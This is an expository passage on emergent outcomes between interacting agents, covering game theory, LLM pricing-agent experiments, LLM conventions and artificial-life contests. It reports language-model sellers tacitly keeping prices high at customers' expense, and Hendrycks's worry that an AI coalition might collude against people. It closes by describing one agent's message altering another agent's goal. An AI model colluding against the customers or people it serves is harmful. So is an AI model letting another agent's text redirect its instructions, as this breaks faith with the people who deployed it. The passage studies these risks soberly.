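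The parties also have reasons to misstate what they want. Suppose a merged company has to choose between two uses for a field. One is worth 30 to A and nothing to B, and the other is worth 40 to B and nothing to A. With equal weights, the company should choose B's use, but A can change the decision by claiming a value of 50. One remedy is to make any party whose claim changes the decision pay for the other's loss. A would then have to pay 40 for something worth 30, so lying would not help. But the payment can't go to B, or B would gain by exaggerating its loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this kind of difficulty is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a sale might or might not be worthwhile, then without outside money no voluntary rule can ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place.

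Exaggerated strength can prevent agreement. If B convinces A that its chance of winning the original war is 60% instead of 40%, while A still claims the 42 units it expects from fighting, the Nash bargain becomes 50 and 50 and B gains 7 units. But if A also exaggerates and claims a 90% chance, A demands at least 63 units and B at least 42, which is more than the 100 available. They may then fight although both would prefer the original bargain. One remedy is for B to promise A a larger share if A proves it is stronger than it looks, so that A has a reason to reveal its strength before a war instead of during one. This works only if A can prove its strength without giving B a way to counter it.

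The need for honesty also depends on how much a war would destroy. If it destroyed 60 of the 100 units, even a party certain of winning would get only 40, so an even split would be better for both sides whatever their true strength. If it destroyed only 30, a party with more than a 71% chance of winning would refuse an even split.

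## When the pair settles on an outcome neither was seeking

When two farm owners merge their farms, they choose the goal that their company will pursue. Other pairs end up in a stable state that nobody chose. The two dams, for example, held a lake in place although each owner had built only to counter the other. Such an outcome is not enough to show that the pair has acquired a goal of its own, because many unintended results are just accidents.

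### When an outcome counts as a target

A joint outcome should be called an emergent target if it meets three conditions. The pair must stay there when nothing disturbs it. The pair's own behaviour must restore the outcome after a small disturbance. The outcome must also lie outside the target sets of both systems.

The wreck after a game of Chicken is stable and neither driver wanted it, but if a tow truck moves one of the cars, the drivers won't put it back. Two language models in dialogue can drift to a position that neither started from, but this counts only if they return to it after an interruption. The office that two heat pumps held at 19.4 degrees meets all three conditions.

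Whether an outcome lies outside both target sets depends on how the observer defines those sets. A firm that always prefers more profit has no target set in the strict sense, so the observer has to pick a benchmark, such as the profit the firm would earn without a rival.

### Potential games

Suppose two firms bottle water from the same spring at no cost. If they bring q₁ and q₂ truckloads to market, each truckload sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂, so each firm's profit is:

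qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂)

Alone, either firm would sell 6 truckloads and earn 36. With a rival in the market, a firm's best reply is to subtract the rival's sales from the 12 and sell half of the remainder. In the table, firm 1 starts alone, then firm 2 enters and they take turns replying.

| Step | q₁ and q₂ | Profits | Joint profit | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 alone | 6 and 0 | 36 and 0 | 36 | 36 |
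| Firm 2 enters | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 | 27 | 45 |
| Firm 1 replies | 4.5 and 3 | 20.3 and 13.5 | 33.8 | 47.3 |
| Firm 2 replies | 4.5 and 3.75 | 16.9 and 14.1 | 30.9 | 47.8 |
| Where they settle | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 48 |

Joint profit goes up and down, and so does firm 1's profit. Firm 2's profit rises throughout, but it would have gone up and down like firm 1's if firm 2 had started alone. The quantity in the last column rises at every step, whichever firm starts:

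P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

Whenever one firm changes its sales, P changes by the same amount as that firm's profit. For example, Firm 2's entry raises both its own profit and P by 9. Every best reply therefore raises P until the firms reach P's only peak, at 4 truckloads each. If a strike cuts one firm's sales for a month, the same replies bring both firms back to that peak.

P equals the firms' joint profit plus q₁q₂, the revenue that each firm's sales cost the other by lowering the price. Neither firm takes into account the loss it causes the other, so they sell more than would maximize their joint profit. If each sold 3 truckloads, they would earn 36 together instead of 32.

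In a 1996 paper, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called a function like P a potential, and a game that has one a potential game. Tikhonov's F plays a similar role for communities of microbes. The prisoner's dilemma also has a potential. With the usual payoffs, it is 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect, so it is highest at mutual defection, where each player gets a payoff of 1.

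The coin-matching game has no potential. If both players show heads, the one who wants a mismatch gains 2 by switching to tails. The matcher then gains 2 by following, the other gains 2 by going back to heads, and the matcher gains 2 by following again. Both are now showing heads again, but the gains add up to 8, and in a potential game the gains around any such loop must add up to zero.

Rock–paper–scissors has no potential for the same reason. Neither does any other game with a finite number of choices in which every equilibrium requires randomness. A potential would have a highest value, and no single player could gain by moving away from it, so that outcome would be an equilibrium without randomness. One-sided influence also rules out a potential of this exact kind. If an upstream farm's pumping changes how much water a downstream farm should use, but not the reverse, no single function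 can track both farms' gains. The farms may still settle, because the upstream farm can take what it wants and the downstream farm can adjust, so the lack of a potential doesn't prove that a pair will never settle.

Even with a potential function, systems may not settle if they all move at once. If three water firms start at zero sales and respond to each other simultaneously, each will sell 6 truckloads, the price will fall to zero, and they will all cut their sales back to zero and start again. If they take turns, they will settle at 3 truckloads each.

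### How the firms could do better

Two water firms that compete every month can hold their sales at 3 truckloads each without a contract if each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose both sell 3 until one sells more, after which both sell 4. A firm that cheats sells 4.5 and earns 20.25 that month instead of 18, but earns only 16 every month after. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values next month's profit at more than about 53% of this month's.

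The threat makes the arrangement stable, but one slip would end it for good. A milder threat works better because it lets the arrangement recover. After any cheating, both firms sell 4 for two months and then go back to 3. A firm that values each month's profit 10% less than the previous month's would lose 3.42 from this punishment, more than the 2.25 it gained by cheating.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts from a similar model that high prices are harder to sustain when the sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more reason to cheat. A forecast for the water firms would therefore need to include how much each firm values future profits, which the profit formula omits.

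### Pricing algorithms

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple algorithms can learn by trial and error to keep prices high. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and revises the estimates as it goes. The programs could not communicate, yet they came to charge more than the competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium of a single round. They responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to the high price over several rounds, so the outcome could recover from a disturbance.

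Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, so it was unclear whether firms would see this in practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) avoided that training period by having two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, but didn't mention coordination or say that its rival was a program.

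Prices ended above the competitive level under two prompts. One told the agents not to undermine profitability, and their profits came close to a monopolist's. The other said that a lower price sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The first prompt again produced higher prices, but the effect was weaker. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with that prompt and in 29% with the other.

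The agents' environment matters as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every sale. After ten million rounds, 25 of 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms had ended near the competitive price. Language-model agents that saw the rival's past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Language-model agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other.

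Some mixed pairs never settled on one price. One agent held its price high and the other learned to sell just below it. Occasionally the first agent dropped its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". Such a cycle would also count as an emergent target if the agents resumed it after an interruption.

### Four sellers from four companies

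In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put the cheapest models from four AI companies into markets with four sellers, for 200 rounds at a time. In the table, 0% is the profit at competitive prices and 100% is the profit if one owner controlled all four sellers.

| Sellers | Average profit on this scale | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 |
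| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

Averaging the results of unmixed markets does not predict the result of a mixed one. Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did with copies of itself, while the market with one of each model earned almost nothing extra. Opening prices and early adjustments explain some of this. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped responding, so the market usually stayed at the price it had reached by then. GPT kept adjusting, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices changing in nearly every market.

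In 14 of GPT's 20 unmixed runs, prices drifted well above the 2.05 that a monopolist would charge, and customers stopped buying, so its low score doesn't mean that it competed. Four of the Gemini runs had a similar result because all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned at competitive prices, though the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have made about 16 times as much profit.

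The frozen price is stable, and clearly no seller was seeking it. But it isn't a Nash equilibrium, and there is little sign that the sellers would have restored it if one of them had changed its price. In Lee's markets as a whole, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. A seller that left 3.00 would probably have met little resistance. These rates come from cuts that the sellers chose to make, so a better test would force one seller's price down for a round and see whether the old price came back. On the present evidence, the markets got stuck at the frozen price rather than having it as a target.

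### A target or an unspoken merger

Each seller would earn more in a round if it alone cut its price, even when they all earn nearly as much as a monopolist and look as if they had merged. In Lee's market, a seller earns 0.20 a round when all four charge the monopoly price. If it cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep charging the monopoly price, it earns 0.34 and each of them earns 0.08.

Fish and colleagues have some evidence about why their agents don't cut prices. They went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The new prices were higher than the original ones by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents also weakly followed each other's prices. Under the more profitable prompt, when a rival's price was 10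 cents lower, an agent's next price was about 1 cent lower.

Fear of a price war gives sellers a reason to keep a truce. Sellers whose goals had merged wouldn't need that fear, because they would already want the joint profit. The mixed markets also look more like a truce than a merging of goals. DeepSeek sellers priced about six cents below Gemini sellers and earned substantially more. Gemini did the most to keep the price up but earned the least of the three models that profited from it.

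Other cases are harder to interpret. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which language-model firms selling two goods divided the market without communicating. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. A single owner of both firms would have divided the market the same way, but each firm also had a selfish reason to leave a market where its rival had lower costs.

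One could settle whether an agent is maximizing joint profit by telling it, truthfully, that its rival's price can no longer change. An agent maximizing joint profit would keep its price, while one that had kept its price high only to avoid retaliation would undercut. Until agents pass such a test, high prices that return after a cut are better described as an "emergent target" than as a "merger", which claims too much. Bichler and colleagues also avoid the word "collusion" because of its implications in competition law.

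### Conventions among language models

Groups can also settle on an unplanned outcome when everyone wants to agree, unlike price-setters, whose interests are opposed. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

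With each of the four models tested, the whole group of agents came to use a single letter, by about the fifteenth round for all but the oldest model. Some letters won much more often than others, even in models whose agents had no measurable preference at the start. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, agents running Llama 3.1 picked M 51% of the time in their first interaction, which was not significantly different from half, and 56% by their third. The bias came from how agents reacted to their earlier interactions. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time.

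Every agent's goal was to match its partner, so the agents' goals didn't collide. A shared letter is stable and meets that goal, so it isn't an emergent target in the strict sense. No agent was seeking that particular letter, though, and testing the agents one at a time before they had any history would not have predicted it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues created a collision by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. With enough of them, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% in one model (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% in another. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker convention even without committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. For most of the models, the researchers counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds, so fewer committed agents might be enough given more time.

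When the group switches, the committed agents get the letter they insist on. The others lose points while the group is divided, but after the switch they match their partners as reliably as before.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged. The models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data, and agreement is almost automatic when agents stick to whatever letter last worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply*, point out that the models, when asked, answered that they were playing against a single partner. If every pair had kept the first letter it matched on, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Memorisation would also not explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn a settled convention.

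The reply is convincing about the group, though each agent's rule may still come from training data. That matters little here, because two thermostats can produce a temperature that no designer intended, even though a designer supplied each one's rule.

### Hendrycks on goals in groups

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses cases like these to warn that even if developers give an AI exactly the right goal, that goal may not come about once the AI is one of many. In systems of many agents, Hendrycks writes, goals are "often subverted, distorted, or replaced by emergent goals".

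The argument begins with delegation. A company's chief executive relies on departments that also want to preserve themselves, and an AI that hands out subtasks may depend on agents with aims of their own. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture campaigned for people to eat more cheese while another federal agency urged them to eat less saturated fat. Parts of one government can thus work against each other, but in this case both agencies kept their goals and only the outcome suffered. Applying the argument to AI also requires evidence that the helper agents have conflicting aims, such as self-preservation. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect this, but copies of one model working on parts of a task need not behave like rival departments.

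Hendrycks adds that dividing a goal into parts can distort it. For example, if one person owned both water firms and told each manager to maximise that firm's profit, the owner would get 32 instead of 36. But the owner could avoid this distortion by choosing better subgoals.

The claim about replacement is the boldest, and Hendrycks's examples support it unevenly. A recession or a nuclear war may be a result nobody wanted, but the argument doesn't show that the participants would restore it after a disturbance. Overfishing fits better, because the owners of the two boats in the earlier lake example would catch any fish that someone put back, and the lake would end up empty again. Similarly, if a few members returned to a seminar that needs a minimum audience, they would find the room half empty and leave again.

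Whether segregation in Thomas Schelling's model counts as an emergent target depends on what the residents want. In the usual version, households move only if too few of their neighbours are like them. A fully segregated town satisfies everyone, so it lies inside their target sets even though nobody aimed for it. It counts as an emergent target only if the residents actively want mixed streets and still end up without them.

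Competition can also push each side towards a danger that both see clearly. Hendrycks imagines a war in which giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, while holding back means certain defeat if the enemy doesn't hold back too. Each side may reasonably accept the risk. If both do, their advantages may cancel out while the danger remains. This is a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides can't verify each other's restraint.

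These cases show that goals can fail in groups, but not how often. Hendrycks selected them because they went wrong, and a fair count would include the standard learners whose competition gave buyers low prices. The more modest conclusion that steering one agent differs from steering the whole system is well supported. Lee's mixed markets would have surprised anyone who had studied each model only alongside others of its kind.

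Hendrycks's proposed remedies include regulation and a coalition of AIs that would restrain, with human help, any member trying to dominate. Hendrycks acknowledges that such a coalition might collude against people. The pricing experiments make that worry more concrete, because the agents in them kept prices high at their customers' expense without exchanging messages.

### Choosing private objectives

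Some engineers choose the joint outcome they want, then design each agent's reward to produce it. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked what reward each agent should pursue so that together they score well on G, a given measure of the whole system. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert set out two requirements for that reward. It must be aligned with G, so that any action by the agent that raises its reward also raises G. It must also be learnable, meaning that it depends much more on the agent's own actions than on everyone else's.

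Paying every agent G itself guarantees alignment, but in a large group it is hard to learn from. If one agent's choice changes G by 1 while the others' choices make it swing by 100, the agent can hardly tell whether it chose well. Tumer and Wolpert's remedy is to pay each agent the difference it makes:

reward = G − (G if this agent had taken some fixed action instead)

The subtracted part doesn't depend on what the agent did, so the reward is still aligned with G. Subtracting it also removes much of the noise from the other agents.

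For the water firms, let G be joint profit and let the fixed action be selling nothing. Firm 1's reward is then:

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) − q₁q₂

This is its own profit minus the revenue it costs firm 2, a loss it used to ignore. Its best reply is now 6 − q₂. If the firms start at 4 truckloads each and firm 1 moves first, it cuts back to 2, and the pair stays there with a joint profit of 36. Under this reward, the firms could divide the total of 6 truckloads differently and still have no reason to change.

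The owners would profit at their customers' expense, because the designer has created a cartel. The method achieves whatever objective the designer supplies, so if G also includes the benefit to buyers, it leads the firms to sell 12 truckloads at a price of zero, which is what the water costs to produce.

Tumer and Wolpert report that such rewards sent data through networks faster than the best possible shortest-path method. The rewards also did far better than giving everyone G as their reward in versions of the El Farol bar problem, where people want to go to a bar only if it isn't too crowded. With 100 people and room for 60, any evening on which exactly 60 go is an equilibrium. But it is hard for people to sort themselves into those who go and those who stay home, because everyone who expects a quiet night goes and makes the bar more crowded.

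The method assumes that a designer controls every agent's reward and can calculate what would have happened otherwise. Wolpert and Tumer note that this is more freedom than a competition regulator has. Sellers that use language models fit these assumptions even less well, because each firm writes its own prompt, which only describes a goal in words.

Changing the payoffs may work better than changing the prompt. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging the agents for expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level even under the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered them further. These results come from one model in a simple market, but *Institutional AI* reports a similar pattern. According to Lee's summary, outside enforcement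 reduced coordination between the firms, while a prompt that only prohibited it did not.

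## Competition between digital organisms that keep adapting

The sellers in the pricing experiments changed their prices from round to round, but the language models behind them stayed the same. Other competitors change during the contest, so measurements of them can go out of date. The sourdough bacteria that evolved without yeast, for example, coexisted with it at first but mostly failed to later. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software, can follow such changes closely because they can save every competitor, match old ones against new ones and repeat the same contest many times.

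### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program gets a share of processor time. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make errors. Random changes to the code create variants. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself.

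Programs could not write over each other, but they could run each other's code, which made parasites possible. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions, and its offspring had no copying routine. They could still reproduce by running the routine of a nearby 80-instruction program. Because they were shorter, they multiplied faster than their hosts. But when hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a routine to run. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

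Later, hosts of 79 instructions appeared that this parasite could not invade. A parasite of 51 instructions was then able to invade them. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length on the same host, and none could invade it.

Some hosts went beyond defence and exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these "hyper-parasites", the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the location and length stored there with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. The parasites died out, leaving a population of close relatives. Shorter programs then evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their kind. Cheaters of 27 instructions followed, which settled between these neighbours and captured the control they passed to each other.

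Ray tested some of these pairings separately but doesn't say how often a run went through the whole sequence. In the longest runs, the direction of change was easier to predict than its timing. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated at first, then gave way to programs of 400 to 800 instructions. The first stage lasted from 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, while the change took only one or two million.

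Parasites could also preserve variety, as the third species did in the rock–paper–scissors example. Of 20 self-copying programs of different lengths, 8 survived without a parasite and 15 with one.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues found in *Computational Life* (2024) that such programs can arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a very simple language. In every epoch, the system joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite either half, and separated them again. Although nothing in the system rewarded copying, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

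Few of these self-copying programs could have been present at the start, since they took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were also about as common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly from programs rewriting themselves and each other.

A later study from an overlapping team at Google, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), disputes part of this. The 2024 experiments could detect self-copying programs only after they had spread, but the later study used a test that recognises a single one. Interaction produced the first self-copying program after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million for purely random strings and only 94,000 for random strings weighted towards useful bytes. Knierim and colleagues therefore argue that interaction is not an unusually powerful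 way to find self-copying programs.

This conclusion depends heavily on the weighting, which the researchers chose with some knowledge of what a copying program needs. When they changed only a few bytes at a time, as interaction does, weighted mutation needed 0.5 to 1.9 million programs, but unweighted mutation needed at least 200 million.

The first self-copying program needs interaction to spread, whichever process produced it. Limiting how far programs could combine pieces they had already copied did not stop self-copying programs from appearing, but it did stop them from taking over. Forecasting a takeover therefore means forecasting both whether a self-copying program will appear and whether it will spread, and its spread is far from certain. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one working self-copying program into a soup of random programs, it took over within 128 epochs in only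 22% of runs, partly because another program could overwrite it before it spread.

Whether copiers arise also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, copiers written by hand often took over the soup, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, much longer than the first copiers seen in other languages. The length of the shortest possible copier might predict whether one will appear, but the evidence is weak because it comes from so few languages.

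### Programs that fight in Core War

Variation in Tierra and the soup was blind. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the variants for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, and a simulator places them at random in a circular memory of 8,000 cells. It then runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can start extra threads, which run different parts of the memory in parallel, and it dies when its last thread stops. Some warriors scatter instructions that stop any thread that runs them. Others copy themselves to many places or search for the enemy before attacking. Unlike in Tierra, any warrior can overwrite any other.

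A battle between two warriors is worth 2 points in total. The simulator spreads them evenly over 80,000 steps and divides each step's points among the warriors still alive. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. If both last to the end, they get 1 each.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short manual for the game and writes a new warrior or tries to improve an existing one. It does not see the results of battles. The system sorts warriors into a grid by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best in each square. This preserves different styles of play, including some that are weak now but may lead to something better. In each round, the system searches for the warrior that scores highest in a battle with all the earlier winners. That warrior then joins the list of opponents and never changes.

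Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of these opponents, but the average program beat or tied only 27.9%. Most had specialized in handling one opponent.

The main experiment had 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior and lasting many rounds. To measure a warrior's generality, Kumar and colleagues counted how many of 317 human-written warriors it could beat or tie with. Because ties count, a warrior can score well by being hard to kill. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the evolved warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones.

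### Similar behaviour, different code

The runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured by each warrior's scores against the human-written opponents. But the code differed as much between runs in late rounds as in early ones when they compared programs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. They liken this combination of similar behaviour and different code to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

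They suggest that behaviour may have a universal attractor, but say the pull towards it is weak and shows up only statistically, across many runs. If the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, but this is partly a result of the method, since each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the battle than the last.

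That explanation doesn't cover the convergence between runs. All 96 runs used the same language model, whose tendencies could have drawn them towards similar behaviour. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) found signs of such tendencies when they ran the same method with four models that exchanged winners. The four models filled 80.6% of the grid of behaviours, while four copies of one model filled 59.0% with the same number of model calls. Mixing models also gave the highest average generality, though most of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

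Kumar and colleagues found less cycling when warriors had to face all past winners instead of only the latest one. They counted 77% fewer sets of three warriors that beat each other as in rock–paper–scissors. A warrior that only has to beat the latest winner may lose to an older one, so the search can go round in circles, like the players in the coin-matching game.

Kumar and colleagues could also partly predict a warrior's generality from its source code, without running any battles. A linear model using embeddings of the code explained about 46% of the variation in generality among warriors it had not seen (R² = 0.461). This is impressive for a game in which a small change to the code can reverse a result. But the model predicts an average over 317 opponents, not the winner of a particular battle, and the same process produced the warriors used to train and test it.

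The name "Digital Red Queen" comes from a hypothesis in biology that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with rivals that are also evolving. In the experiment, new warriors evolve against a growing collection of older ones, which never change. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting many programs evolve at once. Generality might not rise so steadily if both sides kept adapting.

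### Training scores and unfamiliar rivals

Keeping old opponents also seems to help outside Core War. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite strategies for a game of capture the flag between teams of three boats. Their system added past winners to the list of opponents and gave extra weight to the hardest one. Its strategies won 61.7% of games against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 34.2% and 31.2% for two systems that used a fixed list. The better of those two had won 78% of its games against familiar opponents, so its training results greatly overstated how well it would do against unfamiliar ones. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and Li and colleagues' system used more computing power than the others.

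A similar problem appears in *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026), where up to 10,000 cells, each with its own neural network, compete on a grid. Ge and Cheng trained two network designs with each of three methods, then froze the networks and let them compete. Methods that included reinforcement learning scored higher in training than evolution alone. But in the later contests, the winner depended on the network design and the training run. When all six combinations competed at once, the winner also changed with the starting conditions. With three runs of each combination, Ge and Cheng could not identify the best method, but they showed that training scores were an unreliable guide to which method would win.

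### Networks that learn while they compete

In those contests the networks stopped learning before they met. In *Petri Dish NCA*, Zhang, Risi and Darlow let them keep learning as they compete. NCA stands for neural cellular automata, grids in which a small neural network repeatedly updates each cell based on the state of its neighbours. Up to 15 networks share a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and each keeps adjusting its parameters by gradient descent, in small steps that increase its territory.

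Each network proposes changes to the cells it occupies and those next to them. A proposal includes attack values and defence values. A network is strong in a cell if its attack values closely match its rivals' defence values, so its strength can vary from one rival to another. The system converts these strengths into shares of the cell. If two networks have strengths of 1 and 0, and we ignore the background environment, which also competes, they get 73% and 27%. A network needs about 40% to survive in a cell, so the weaker one loses its place. With strengths of 0.2 and 0, they would get 55% and 45%, and both would stay.

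A network's reward is the logarithm of its total territory, so doubling a small territory earns as much as doubling a large one.

*Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, Sakana AI's summary of its own work, lists cycles, territorial defence and spontaneous cooperation among its results. The evidence is videos, selected frames and one graph of territory sizes, and Zhang and colleagues call their results preliminary. The graph, which covers a single run, shows two groups of networks whose territories grow and shrink in turn. Describing this as "cooperation" is an interpretation. Two networks may grow together because each helps the other or because a common rival has weakened. Removing one of the two would help to distinguish these explanations.

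### Does learning keep the contest stable?

A 2026 follow-up lets users change the rules of such a contest in a web browser while it runs. Its announcement, Sakana AI's *Digital Ecosystems*, reports that learning unexpectedly stabilised the whole system by pushing back networks that had spread too far and encouraging stagnant ones to grow.

*Digital Ecosystems*, the accompanying paper by Darlow, suggests a less surprising explanation for the coexistence. Instead of learning simply to increase their own territory, the networks now train on one formula that covers all the competitors, gives most weight to the smallest and adds a bonus for equal populations. Small populations also get extra strength, and any network that nearly dies out gets five new cells. Darlow therefore says that the coexistence is not "emergent stability", and that switching off this rescue would show whether it could sustain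 itself. The shared formula also makes the arrangement closer to a merger imposed by the designer than to a balance between rivals.

Learning did not always calm the competition either. Darlow started six runs from the same saved state, using three standard learning methods, each at a low and a high speed. With plain gradient descent, all five competitors settled at steady sizes. When each step also carried over momentum from earlier steps, they took turns dominating, and at the higher speed one was permanently shut out. With Adam, a method that adjusts its own step sizes, one competitor's territory varied about ninefold at the lower speed, and at the higher speed a single competitor briefly took about 75% of the grid. These differences come from counts of the cells each competitor held, but Darlow ran each setting only once.

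Exact forecasts were impossible even from identical starting points. In two reruns from the same saved state with the same settings, 26% of the cells had different owners after 94 steps, because the browser's calculations are not exactly repeatable. Most of the differences were along contested borders, and the overall pattern stayed similar. Darlow describes the other findings, including neighbours that began to share territory in checkerboard patterns, as qualitative observations.

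Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Many Worlds* that without these balancing measures, the original system frequently freezes, turns into noise or ends with one network covering the grid, though they don't say how often. They added a second level of selection. Thirty grids, or "worlds", run side by side, and the system scores each by how much it differs from past worlds and from the other current ones. At regular intervals it replaces the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring worlds. This selection favoured faster and noisier learning, which Berdica and colleagues credit with keeping the contest unsettled and so preventing worlds from freezing.

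In worlds with seven networks, several networks coexisted in nearly every frame throughout the experiment. This is weaker evidence against collapse than it seems, because the threshold was low, a noisy world would also meet it, and the figure was already near its maximum before selection had much time to act. A second measure, of complexity, averaged 0.21. It is better evidence because it is zero for both perfect order and pure noise, but the comparison with the original system relies on selected frames. The most striking results, such as shapes that crawl like amoebae or shoot out clusters of cells, are descriptions of particular worlds.

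### New tactics or a new objective

A chess player who switches openings has changed tactics, while one who starts trying to lose, perhaps to encourage a child, has changed goals. The two can look alike for a few moves, but we should predict different play from them, because the player with new tactics will still take an easy win.

In Digital Red Queen, the opponents change from round to round, but the scoring rule stays the same, so the goal is still to win. Kumar and colleagues describe this as adaptation to a changing objective, which is true in the sense that a warrior that would have won round three may do badly in round four. The individual warriors don't change, since the search replaces them with new ones.

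The networks in the original Petri Dish system also change their tactics, but their reward is always territory. The reward is different in *Digital Ecosystems* because Darlow changed it. In the worlds that Berdica and colleagues evolved, two fixed objectives conflict. A network that took over its whole grid would meet its own objective, but the second level of selection would then tend to discard its world for being dull. None of these networks could alter its own reward, so the experiments can't show whether competition would lead one to do so.

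Tierra is harder to classify because nobody gave its programs an objective. Ray writes that they "invent their own fitness functions", since success at first depended on copying quickly and later also on exploiting other programs or resisting them. But in the weak sense in which a population can have a goal, the goal was always to leave more copies.

The hyper-parasites come closest to changing another system's objective. Flint's standard is how small a change would give a system a different target, and by that standard a parasite's processor was very easy to retarget. Once a hyper-parasite replaced two stored numbers, the processor copied the hyper-parasite instead. The parasite's code was still intact, though, and would have gone on making parasites if it had run on another processor.

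## What language models do to each other's stances and tasks

In the Petri dish experiments, no network could change a rival's reward. A language model's goal is easier for a rival to change because it is usually a piece of text. Suppose a travel company instructs an agent to book the cheapest flight, and an airline's agent then writes that passengers often regret buying the cheapest flight. Both messages are now in the transcript that the model reads before it acts. Contact with another agent can therefore change what an agent pursues, as well as how well it succeeds.

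Such a change does not necessarily outlast the conversation. The conversation doesn't alter the model's parameters, so a fresh copy that hasn't seen the transcript will follow the original instruction. The goal a model holds therefore depends on both the model and its transcript.

### Debates between different models

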